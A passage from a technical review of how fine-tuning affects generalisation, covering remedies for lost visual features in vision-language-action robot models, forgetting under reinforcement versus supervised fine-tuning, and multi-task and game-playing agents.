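| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |

If each scene has three boards, as the three possible answers suggest, guessing would succeed about a third of the time. OpenVLA does no better than that on five of the eight concepts. PrismaticVLM was already close to guessing on laundry symbols, so its accuracy had little room to fall there.

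Colour is the exception, and Kachaev and colleagues suggest that it survives because it is useful for control and appears in robot data. The test has a weakness in that one model answers in words while the other has to act, but the colour score helps address this. If OpenVLA's trouble were in moving the carrot, it should have done badly on colour too. Training on robot actions therefore appears to have made the network worse on these symbols, as the strong claim predicts.

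### An alignment loss

As a remedy, Kachaev and colleagues added a loss that keeps the VLA's features close to those of a general image encoder. For each of the k patches of an image, let hⱼ be the VLA's features in a middle layer and zⱼ the features from a frozen encoder called C-RADIOv3. A small network P converts hⱼ to the same length as zⱼ. The full loss is

L = L_action − λ · (1/k) Σⱼ cos(P(hⱼ), zⱼ),

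where L_action is the behaviour-cloning loss and λ = 0.2. The second term falls as the two sets of features become more alike.

They kept P's weights fixed, because a trainable P could learn to match C-RADIOv3 without any change in the VLA's features. Training P lowered success with new objects and instructions from 61% to 54%. Aligning the image encoder instead of the middle layers lowered success to 55%, which suggests that most of the damage happens where the network combines images with language.

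The researchers then fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 demonstrations in a simulator and tested it on 13 kinds of change. Adding the alignment loss raised average success from 53% to 61% with new objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% with new textures and image noise, and from 33% to 39% with new positions. Kachaev and colleagues report a gain of up to 10% over ordinary fine-tuning, but these averages give relative gains of about 13%, 10% and 16%.

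The alignment loss did not restore the model's lost ability to recognise symbols. On VL-Think, the aligned model improved on colour (to 82%) and shape (to 48%), but it stayed at 28% on traffic signs and fell to 27% on weather symbols. The loss was applied only on robot scenes, which contain few signs to learn from.

### Freezing and duplicating the encoder

A simpler way to preserve features is to freeze the weights that compute them, but the results conflict. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's image encoder during fine-tuning, success fell to between 1% and 5% on all 13 tests. Driess and colleagues froze an entire VLM and trained only the action expert, and the robot never managed to fold a shirt. They concluded that a VLM trained without robot data lacks features that control needs.

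Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, found that freezing parts of a model can help if the language layers stay trainable. Their small VLA, MiniVLA-OFT, has two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. With everything trainable, it succeeded in 13.5% of familiar trials and 8.9% of trials with new scenes or objects. Freezing both image encoders raised these rates to 20% and 15%, and freezing only one raised both rates to around 30% or more. Freezing the language layers lowered the rates to 0% and 1.2%.

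This explains the failure reported by Driess and colleagues, who froze the language layers too, but not the one reported by Kachaev and colleagues, who froze only the image encoder. Kachaev and colleagues started with a VLA that had already trained on robot data and adapted it to a new simulator, while Huang and colleagues started with the original VLM. Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the fixed features and the changing layers above them, but the same mismatch should have affected MiniVLA-OFT.

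Another option is to keep a frozen encoder beside a trainable one. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, joined the two sets of features:

z = [φ_frozen(o), φ_trained(o)].

They also had the model write each action as ordinary digits, such as "0.0312", so that it could reuse what it learned about numbers from text. They filled half of each training batch with images paired with questions or captions instead of robot recordings.

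| Success rate of OpenVLA | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes | Picking up a can, reworded instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.0% | 52.4% | 12.1% |
| Digits and mixed data | 78.2% | 73.1% | 62.5% |
| The same with a frozen encoder | 78.5% | 76.6% | 84.5% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the frozen encoder. It makes almost no difference in familiar scenes, but adds 3.5 points in changed scenes and 22 points on the reworded instruction, as the argument for general features would lead us to expect. The first row is harder to interpret because ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline, oddly did better in changed scenes than in familiar ones. The 43-point gain in familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence about how much damage fine-tuning does.

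### Limiting how far each part can move

Instead of freezing weights, Huang and colleagues' own method, MAPS, limits how far each part of the network can drift from its pre-trained weights. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights of one part, θ̃ its weights after an ordinary training step, and d the distance between them. The method then moves the weights part of the way back:

θ = θ̃ − λᵣ · (θ̃ − θ₀), with λᵣ = λ · max(0, d − d_prev) / d,

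where d_prev is the distance before the step. Suppose a step increases the distance from 4 to 5. With λ = 0 the weights stay at 5, with λ = 0.5 they return to 4.5, and with λ = 1 they return to 4. The correction applies only when moving back towards θ₀ would also reduce the task loss.

λ is highest for DINOv2, lower for SigLIP, and falls to zero for the language layers. Huang and colleagues chose this order after their freezing tests, in which DINOv2's sense of depth and shape seemed the most worth protecting. Using the same λ everywhere helped less.

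With MAPS, MiniVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 13.5% to 30.0% on familiar tasks and from 8.9% to 35.8% with new scenes and objects. The larger OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 23.0% on familiar tasks but rose from 8.7% to 17.1% under changed conditions. On a real robot arm trained with 600 demonstrations, success rose from 40.0% to 72.5% on familiar tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on altered ones, though each task had only ten trials.

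Huang and colleagues also trained models on 90 simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and tested them, without further training, on four other sets of LIBERO tasks. No version of any model averaged more than 7%. MAPS raised the average from 0% to 4.75% for MiniVLA-VQ, a variant of the same small model with a different action format, and from 5.0% to 5.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Preserving visual features did little to help the models perform new tasks. The test does not show whether the features caused the low scores, because the models got no training on those tasks.

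### Protecting layers and mixing in captions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, apply similar protection earlier, while a VLM trains on a broad mix of robot data. During this stage, they freeze the image encoder and the lower half of the language layers of their model, VLAct, and include image captions in the training data. For the final task, they unfreeze everything and attach a new action module.

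Protecting these layers raised success from 77.1% to 80.5% on RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots tested in clean scenes like those in training. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera, lighting, layout and wording of familiar tasks, it raised success from 78.9% to 82.6%. Freezing only the image encoder gave about two thirds of each gain.

Adding captions seemed to help more, raising the LIBERO-Plus score from 75.0% to 82.6%. But 75.0% is also the published score of a model that skipped the broad robot training, so some of the gain may come from other parts of the method. Adding text-only conversations, which contain nothing about images or robots, also raised the score above 75.0%. If that result holds, part of the benefit comes from continuing to train the network on the kind of task it learned originally, not from any particular fact about objects.

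Compared with the model that skipped robot pre-training, the full method raised success with a moved camera from 47.0% to 73.9% but lowered success with reworded instructions from 87.0% to 81.5%. Captions and frozen layers therefore did not fully protect the model's ability to handle reworded instructions, which depends most directly on language.

### Negative transfer between action modules

Yang and colleagues also found negative transfer when the task stayed the same. They pre-trained the VLM on robot data with one type of action module, discarded the module, and fine-tuned the VLM with another type. The modules were OFT, which predicts movements directly, and PI and GR00T, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement.

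| Modules used in robot pre-training | RoboTwin success with a new PI module |
|---|---:|
| No robot pre-training | 60.5% |
| OFT | 55.1% |
| OFT and GR00T | 63.1% |
| OFT, GR00T and PI | 77.0% |

Pre-training with OFT alone lowered success with PI by 5.4 points compared with no robot pre-training, even though every weight could adapt during fine-tuning. With a new OFT module, the same kind of pre-training raised success from 61.7% to 78.8%. A likely cause of the drop with PI is that the features suited only one kind of module, much as the features in Arnold and Sha's jumping game were poorly arranged for a new head. Pre-training probably did not discard information about the actions, because the actions that the network learned to predict did not depend on the module.

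Adding GR00T to pre-training removed the loss, even though pre-training still did not include PI. The network then had to produce features that two different modules could use.

Training on actions can also help a model adapt to large changes. Yang and colleagues pre-trained VLAct only on one-armed and two-armed robots, then fine-tuned it to control a humanoid robot, which has different movements and controls. VLAct succeeded in 54.0% of trials, compared with 48.8% for the same VLM without robot pre-training.

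### Blocking gradients from the action module

Driess and colleagues' remedy, knowledge insulation, changes which errors can alter the VLM. The VLM learns to predict actions as tokens, while the action expert learns to produce the same actions as continuous movements. To train the expert, they blend a recorded movement a with random noise ω,

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ lies between 0 and 1, and the expert predicts ω − a. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. When the robot acts, the expert starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps.

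The expert reads the VLM's features, but a stop-gradient operation makes training treat them as constants. The expert's loss therefore cannot change the VLM:

∂L_expert / ∂θ_VLM = 0.

The VLM still learns from the action tokens and from ordinary image-and-text data. Driess and colleagues stress that the block makes sense only if the VLM learns to predict actions through those tokens. Without any action signal, the VLM would be frozen, an approach that had already failed.

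They tested the method on a robot that had to put named objects into a kitchen drawer in a room absent from its training data. The method did better than all the alternatives, including the same model without the gradient block, which had trouble following instructions. Adding image-and-text data to the training was especially important for handling unfamiliar objects. After fine-tuning on LIBERO tasks, the model averaged 94.3% across four test sets, compared with 94.2% for π₀, an earlier model that lets the expert's gradients through. π₀ also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table.

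The method has spread quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, presents it as a refinement that applies to several designs. *FineART* (2026) uses it for two-armed robots. *LabVLA* (2026) uses it for laboratory robots, on the grounds that the expert's gradients would otherwise weaken the model's grasp of instructions and rare instruments.

The knowledge insulation result does not fit well with a simple trade-off between in-distribution gains and robustness. The VLM trains on the same actions whether or not gradients from an untrained module are blocked, so its features are task-specific either way. Much of the harm came from those gradients rather than from the actions.

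### Whether the remedies cost familiar performance

If general and task-specific features competed for limited capacity, protecting the general ones should lower performance on familiar tasks. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of a single remedy. Because the tests differ, scores are comparable only within a cell.

| Remedy | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
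|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment loss (Kachaev and colleagues) | Not reported | 54% → 60% |
| Frozen image encoders, MiniVLA-OFT (Huang and colleagues) | 13.5% → 20.0% | 8.9% → 15.0% |
| Extra frozen encoder (Grover and colleagues) | 78.2% → 78.5% | 73.1% → 76.6% |
| Limits by module, MiniVLA-OFT (Huang and colleagues) | 13.5% → 30.0% | 8.9% → 35.8% |
| Limits by module, OpenVLA-OFT (Huang and colleagues) | 23.0% → 23.0% | 8.7% → 17.1% |
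| Limits by module, MiniVLA-VQ (Huang and colleagues) | 44.0% → 42.5% | 32.9% → 34.4% |
| Protected lower layers (Yang and colleagues) | 77.1% → 80.5% | 78.9% → 82.6% |
| Blocked gradients (Driess and colleagues) | 94.2% → 94.3% | Better in an unseen room |

The largest loss under familiar conditions is 1.5 points. A dual encoder caused a larger loss in one of Huang and colleagues' LIBERO tests, where it lowered performance under familiar conditions from 79% to 75% while raising performance on new tasks from 0% to 2.75%. A version with more weights avoided the loss. The trade-off in these models therefore comes at least partly from the training method.

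Some of the gains may come from reduced overfitting and have little to do with general features. MiniVLA-OFT succeeded in fewer than one in seven trials on familiar tasks before any remedy, and almost any restraint on a large network can help when it overfits a small dataset. Huang and colleagues attribute their gain on familiar real-robot tasks to reduced overfitting. Ordinary fine-tuning already worked well for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, and there MAPS lowered performance on familiar tasks from 92% to 90% and barely changed performance on new ones.

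Most of the changed conditions alter appearance, wording or position but not the aim of the task. The studies therefore show that engineers can often preserve robustness to such changes with little effort, but they provide much less evidence about tasks with a different aim.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of computer tasks

The VLA studies mostly use behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning narrows the training differently, by rewarding success on a limited set of tasks. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied it to UI-Tars-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. They took the training tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications, such as editing documents and browsing the web.

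Their starting point was GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The advantage of an attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

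When all eight attempts fail, as often happens in OSWorld, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. ARPO therefore stores successful attempts and, in these cases, replaces one failure with a stored success, which then has an advantage of about 2.65. Lu and colleagues also kept only the 128 tasks that the original model could complete at least once in 16 tries.

To test generalisation, they compared success on the tasks used for training with success on other OSWorld tasks.

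| Model | Training tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| UI-Tars-1.5 | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| After GRPO | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| After ARPO | 81.3% | 56.3% |

ARPO gained 37.5 points on the training tasks and about one point on the others. The percentages are consistent with a split of the 128 tasks into 32 for training and 96 held out. If so, GRPO's loss on the held-out tasks is equivalent to three tasks and ARPO's gain is equivalent to one, both well within chance variation. Lu and colleagues describe the effect on held-out tasks as hardly any benefit in one place and as moderate improvement in another. The first description fits the figures better.

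This is good evidence for the weak claim but no evidence for the strong one. The gain from narrow training nearly vanished on other tasks, but the model remained about as capable on them as before training. Those tasks used the same kind of desktop, so they were closer to near-OOD than far-OOD.

Reinforcement learning on a narrow task sometimes harms a pre-trained model, as with the robot policy in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, but it can also improve performance on other tasks. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), the vision-language model ViGaL improved at visual mathematics problems after reinforcement learning on simple games such as Snake, although the games contained no such problems. The games may have trained spatial reasoning that the mathematics also required.

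### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

ARPO's small effect on other tasks fits a broader comparison between fine-tuning large models with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers or actions, as in behaviour cloning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found that reinforcement learning carried over better to variants of the trained task, with changed rules and changed images, in a card game and a navigation task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how training on a new task affects performance on old ones.

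Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, ran many training settings for each, and compared models that had reached the same level on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of the old abilities. Models of up to 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on the chemistry questions.

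In the Atari comparison, objectives that used reward were the most task-specific. Here the method that learns only from reward did less damage than imitation, so the degree of task-specificity cannot by itself explain forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the cause is how far the model's behaviour moves on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the possible answers y:

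KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)],

where π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one. It is zero when the two behave identically.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised training. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the original model gives the first with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the right ones, which leads towards probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised training on a dataset that contains only the second answer leads towards a probability of 1 for that answer. At these limits, both models are always right, but the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) between the new model π and the original π₀ is about 0.92 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove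 that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct policy closest to the original by this measure.

To test the explanation, they built a small problem in which a network learned to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it explained 71%.

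They also computed the set of correct labels that required the smallest change in behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A further test suggests that the choice of answers mattered more than the training method, since a network that imitated one trained by reinforcement learning forgot no more than its teacher.

In the robot experiment, the supervised demonstrations came from another model, RT-1, and may have differed from how OpenVLA would have done the task. Demonstrations closer to OpenVLA's own behaviour might have caused less forgetting. Reinforcement learning, however, can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally, so Lu and colleagues had to leave out tasks that their model never completed.

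### Lost features and lost behaviour

As with the altered Atari games, a model that fails an old test after fine-tuning may have lost the features it needs, or may still have them but no longer use them properly. If it still has them, brief retraining should restore its old performance. Otherwise, it should need about as much data as a model that never had them.

Kachaev and colleagues trained simple linear readouts on each model's visual features to recognise 100 kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy was 79.9% for OpenVLA before their fine-tuning, 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.1% after fine-tuning with the alignment loss. The 2.4-point drop after ordinary fine-tuning is small compared with the drops on VL-Think, although those compare OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM and test symbols instead of everyday objects. OpenVLA may still distinguish many of the signs but have lost the link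 between their names and its actions. Training a readout on pictures of the VL-Think boards would help to settle this.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured changes in features more directly by passing Wikipedia paragraphs through the language models and checking whether each model still represented the same paragraphs as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change, models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and those fine-tuned on supervised answers 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed features unrelated to that task.

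However, a network can rearrange a feature without losing it. In the clothing and digits problem, the size of the change in the network's internal activity explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the change in behaviour. Some networks' internal activity changed a great deal, but they forgot little. To find out how much a VLA has lost, an experimenter could retrain it briefly on a few of the old image questions, test it on the rest, and compare it with the original VLM and a network that had never learned them. Rapid recovery on questions outside the retraining set would mean that most of the features had survived.

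## What the trade-off means for building general-purpose agents

The fine-tuning studies started with models that were already pre-trained. A developer building an agent from scratch can also choose its training tasks. In the two-bit game, training on both tasks made colour, as well as position, useful for the encoder to keep. If the training tasks are varied enough, features that help with them should also describe the environment.

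### More tasks in training

Taiga and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They pre-trained an IMPALA agent on several variants of one Atari game, then fine-tuned it on variants it had never played. With the amount of pre-training data fixed, agents pre-trained on more variants generalised better. The advantage could persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, which surprised the researchers and hints that variety improved the agent's features rather than merely giving it a head start. Network size became critical as the number of variants grew.

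IMPALA learns from reward, so variety made its task-specific training more general without a task-agnostic objective. But variants of one game share most of their rules, and Taiga and colleagues chose them partly to limit interference between tasks. Interference is common when one network learns very different tasks. A game that awards thousands of points produces larger errors than one that awards single points, so it dominates the updates. Updates from two tasks can also push the same weight in opposite directions.

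Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, tackled both problems. They trained value-based agents on 283 tasks, in groups of up to 85. They put each task's rewards on a common scale and had the network predict which range a return falls into, so that large rewards no longer produce large errors. They also gave the network a learned vector that identifies the task and made the value network much bigger. Conflicts between tasks became rarer as the network grew, and its size accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Without these changes, a standard algorithm scored lower when trained on many tasks than when trained on one.

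The multi-task agents also learned new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch, and the advantage grew with the number of pre-training tasks. This positive transfer came from a purely task-specific objective, which counts against the strong claim. However, the new tasks came from the same benchmarks, so they were near-OOD at most.

Training on more tasks does not always cause more interference. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that alternated at random among four tasks did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone. The result is less clear with 26 Atari games. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that a single agent had a higher mean score than 26 specialists but a lower median, so large gains in some games probably raised the mean despite losses in others. In *SCOPE* (2026), which models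 first-person shooters as video, mixing two game series destabilised the simplest form of training, but mixing seven titles did not. The seven-title dataset was also more than six times as large, so its variety may not be the only reason training remained stable.

### Adding prediction to reward

A developer can also combine many tasks with a general objective. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*) studied MR.Q, an agent that learns values while its encoder learns to predict the next features, the reward and whether the episode ends. They trained it on 200 tasks, then fine-tuned it separately on each of 28 others for 200,000 steps. They compared it with Newt, which plans with a learned world model.

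| Average score on 28 new tasks | Before fine-tuning | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MR.Q | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Newt | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Newt also learns to predict, so its lower scores do not show what prediction contributes. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this more directly by removing MR.Q's encoder and the predictive losses that train it. Performance on the training tasks fell in three of four groups and stayed about the same in the fourth. In one group, the number of directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the features dropped from 89 to 21. But this ablation removes part of the network as well as the predictive losses, and even without both, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all four groups.

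In a smaller but cleaner test on single tasks, adding predictive losses to PPO raised its scores on two simulated bodies at all four network sizes. Without those losses, enlarging the network improved scores little or not at all. This is good evidence for combining prediction with reward on familiar tasks, but nobody ran the same comparison on the 28 new tasks.

### Distant games need practice on arrival

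Training on a variety of game worlds seems to help less as the new task becomes more distant. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a study of 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. More data improved play in the training worlds, while more variety improved play in related worlds but did little for distant ones. Early in training, the agents mostly learned to use the controls, which helped almost everywhere. Later they learned about particular worlds, which did not help in distant games. The result supports the weak claim and suggests that skill with a keyboard and mouse transfers more widely than knowledge of any game.

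*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) reports a similar limit for prediction. Its world models trained on between 2 and 20 games and were then tested on five new ones. Before any training on the new games, none of the models predicted more than 3% of frames exactly. After training on 1,000 steps of human play in the new games, models with broader pre-training had lower error on the parts of the screen that changed. This error fell from 35.2% to 31.5% as the number of pre-training games rose to eight, and then levelled off. For most amounts of data, a few recordings from each of 20 games worked better than many recordings from fewer games. The study used one training run per model, and the adaptation method was tuned on the same five games.

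An agent can also learn an unfamiliar task without updating a network's weights. Luo and colleagues describe Twin, a system that explores an unfamiliar game, writes a program that reproduces its behaviour, and uses that program to search for good actions. Twin solved 179 of the 183 levels it faced in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without written instructions. These games are compact and Twin receives structured input, so the approach may not suit a robot with a camera.

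### Shared features and a small task-specific part

Another design shares features across all tasks and confines the differences to a small part of the agent. *Learning to Adapt* (Naveen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated quadcopter that has to follow a flight path. Each path τ is a task. The physics is the same in every task, but the reward differs because it depends on how closely the quadcopter follows that task's path.

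Their method, RepMT, looks for features φ that can express both the reward and the physics:

r(s, a, τ) = φ(s, a) · θ(τ) and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′).

Here θ(τ) is a set of weights for the task, and μ(s′) describes the next state. Substituting both into the definition of Q gives

Q(s, a, τ) = φ(s, a) · [θ(τ) + γ Σ μ(s′) V(s′, τ)] = φ(s, a) · w(τ),

where the sum runs over possible next states. The task therefore affects the value only through the weights w(τ). A reward based on distance fits this form well. If p is the quadcopter's position and p\* the target, then

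|p − p\*|² = |p|² − 2p · p\* + |p\*|²,

so the features |p|², p and 1 serve every target, and a new target changes only their weights. Successor features divide up value in a similar way but describe where a particular policy leads. RepMT's features are meant to describe the physics under any policy.

Training has these steps:

1. The quadcopter flies the training paths and stores what happens.
2. A contrastive loss, much like SPR's in the Atari study, trains φ and μ to match each state and action with the state that followed.
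3. An update like Q-learning's fits w(τ) to the rewards. Its errors also adjust φ, so the features are not purely task-agnostic.
4. The policy learns to choose actions with high values, with some randomness to encourage exploration.
5. For new paths, φ and μ stay frozen while w and the policy continue to learn.

The training paths had three basic shapes. The researchers then tested mixtures of those shapes, as well as new, more complex curves. Fine-tuning on the new curves took a tenth as many iterations as the original training. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard learner, and CTRL has a similar predictive loss but no division by task.

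| Success rate | Training paths | Mixtures | New curves, before fine-tuning | New curves, after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RepMT | 100% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| SAC | 60% | 60% | 27% | 40% |
| CTRL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of RepMT's 60-point lead over SAC on the new curves was already there on the training paths. Each method had five runs. The spread that Naveen and colleagues report for SAC is possible only if three runs succeeded every time on the training paths and two always failed. On the new curves after fine-tuning, two succeeded and three failed, so SAC had one fewer successful run when the task changed. The experiment therefore shows that RepMT learns more reliably, but gives much less evidence that its shared features transfer better. CTRL failed even on the training paths, so it is a poor test of what the division by task adds.

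Nauman and colleagues found that strictly dividing an agent into shared features and task-specific heads is not always best. A single network that takes the task vector as input did better at every size than a network with separate heads for each task, and separate heads beat single-task agents only once the network was large. Separate heads have to use the same features for every task, whereas a network that receives the task vector can adjust its features to the task.

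### Labelling video with actions

Recordings with actions are scarce, but video is plentiful. An inverse-dynamics model can supply the missing actions. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, used this to prepare a robot model with desktop video games. In a month, 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games, along with every key press and mouse movement. The researchers trained a model on such recordings to predict each action aₜ from earlier actions and from the screen, including a short stretch τ of what came next:

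L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₊τ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The model also predicts when each action happened, so it can skip periods when the player did nothing. Training it cost about $800 in computing time. It did better than models made for single games and worked on games it had not trained on, so the researchers used it to label more than 1,000 hours of YouTube video. They then trained a second, one-billion-parameter model on the labelled video and 259 hours of human play, and adapted it to robots. The second model succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO and 83.3% on a navigation benchmark called CANVAS, matching or beating models up to seven times its size.

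D2E uses inverse dynamics, a task-agnostic objective, to obtain more data for a task-specific one, in which the robot model learns to imitate the players' actions. Choi and colleagues report consistent improvements from the game data, even though games and robots differ in appearance, controls and aims. The comparison with larger models does not measure how much the game data helped, because those models differ in many other ways. π₀ also already did nearly as well on LIBERO.

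Video of people can also help robots. *HumanScale* (2026) pre-trained a model on between 100 and 5,000 hours of first-person video, then trained it on robot tasks. The model's error in predicting robot actions fell steadily with the logarithm of the hours of video, on both familiar and new tasks. The paper credits the variety of the video, which it says encourages "a more general and less task-specific representation". However, a plot of error against hours cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, and a lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot succeeds more often.

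*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) separates the amount of data from its variety more carefully. It compared two series of datasets of increasing length. The first added tasks and scenes as the hours grew, while the second had wide coverage from the start. At 100 hours, the first covered 62 tasks and the second covered 2,288. Performance rose faster with added hours in the first series, and the difference in the rate of improvement was more than twice as large in changed scenes as in clean ones. Both series draw on the same 5,000-hour collection, so the first may have improved faster partly because it started lower. That would still be evidence for variety, since the first series' only disadvantage at 100 hours was its narrower coverage.

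How the recordings are collected also matters. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a video model on recordings of a robot playing with objects on its own. The model kept improving with up to 30 hours of play, while recordings focused on successful attempts brought only marginal gains. Play includes failures and odd contacts that a skilled demonstrator avoids. The Atari comparison of weak and expert recordings had a similar result.

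### What current game agents train on

Current generalist game agents rely heavily on imitation learning, and some also use reinforcement learning. *NitroGen* (2026) and *Game2Player* (2026) each describe one such agent, and Luo and colleagues' survey covers two more, Gamer and Player-1.

| Agent | Training data | Training method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games, with actions read from gamepad displays on the screen | Imitation | About 10% better on average than training from scratch, in tests on games left out of pre-training |
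| Game2Player, 9 billion parameters | 307 hours of play in 568 web games that an AI agent adapted | Training on recorded play | Progress in games outside the collection rose from 30.0% to 53.1% |
| Gamer | About 2,400 hours of play, then 1,000 annotated hours from one game | Further pre-training, instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning | Success on two new quests in that game rose from 34.4% and 47.9% to 80.0% and 83.6% |
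| Player-1 | 6,044 recordings and 16 synthetic environments | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 38.3% success on 300 Minecraft tasks, against 12.6% for the best other model tested |

NitroGen's result is the most useful for judging the strong claim, because the pre-trained model and the one trained from scratch had the same architecture, data from the new game and computing budget. Pre-training by imitation on other games still gave a positive transfer gain. Game2Player trained a general vision-language model on actions, which improved its play in games that shared no tasks with the training set. OpenVLA, by contrast, lost symbol recognition, perhaps because the game models were still tested on gameplay, though with different content from their training.

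Gamer's reinforcement learning helped with new quests in a familiar game, which is a smaller change. None of these results comes from comparing training objectives on the same recordings, as Kim and colleagues did on Atari. They justify more variety and additional stages of training, but don't show whether prediction would have worked better than imitation. Some developers also protect general features from the start. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes an agent whose vision encoder stays frozen during training on 150 hours of automatically scripted play from Minecraft and Roblox.

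### The price of generality on Atari

A developer can instead accept specialisation and train a separate agent for each task. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with such specialists. The models received written rules, recent frames and feedback on their score, and each played 20 Atari games for 30 seconds at a time. Public reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on a single game, were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them.

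AtariBench pauses the game while a model decides what to do, so the gap would probably have been wider in normal play. On four other benchmarks that Luo and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points to 17.6 when the game kept running. An 8-billion-parameter version of Gamer fell by only 4.4 points to 29.5.

The vision-language models' main weakness was motion. They correctly answered 61% to 100% of short questions about what was on the game screen or where it was, but only 47% to 74% of those about how things were moving. In a sample of 300 turns, a judge model found 106 failures and attributed 41 of them to motion or trajectories. Lack of information about motion probably also held back Kim and colleagues' image encoders.

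In AtariBench, the specialists had trained on each game's reward and the vision-language models had not, so comparing their scores does not isolate the performance lost by using general features. Fine-tuning one of the vision-language models on the same games would give a fairer estimate. The models tested, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Luo and colleagues discuss.

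The benchmark also does not measure the drawbacks of specialisation, because Fu and colleagues tested the specialists only on their own games. Four of the 20 games had no specialist, while every vision-language model could attempt all of them. Blüml and colleagues had already found that specialists can lose nearly all their points after a change of colour. An operator who knows which game is coming could sensibly load its specialist and keep a general model for everything else. That requires a training run for every familiar game and a reliable way to notice when a familiar game has changed.

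### Choosing for the expected change

The right choice depends on what the agent is likely to face after training.

| Expected change | Recommended training | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Train on the task's own rewards or demonstrations, and let the encoder adapt | High |
| New colours, lighting or backgrounds | Start with a broad visual encoder, limit how far fine-tuning can move it, and augment the images for changes that are easy to foresee | Fairly high, though the best mix varies |
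| New layouts under familiar rules | Train on many layouts, and consider planning with learned dynamics if there is time to compute | Moderate, as much of the evidence comes from simple games |
| New aims in the same environment | Train on many different goals or rewards there, and give the network a description of the task | Moderate to low, as few experiments change the aim alone |
| New games or new rules | Train on as many kinds of game as possible, add a predictive objective, and allow for practice on arrival | Low |

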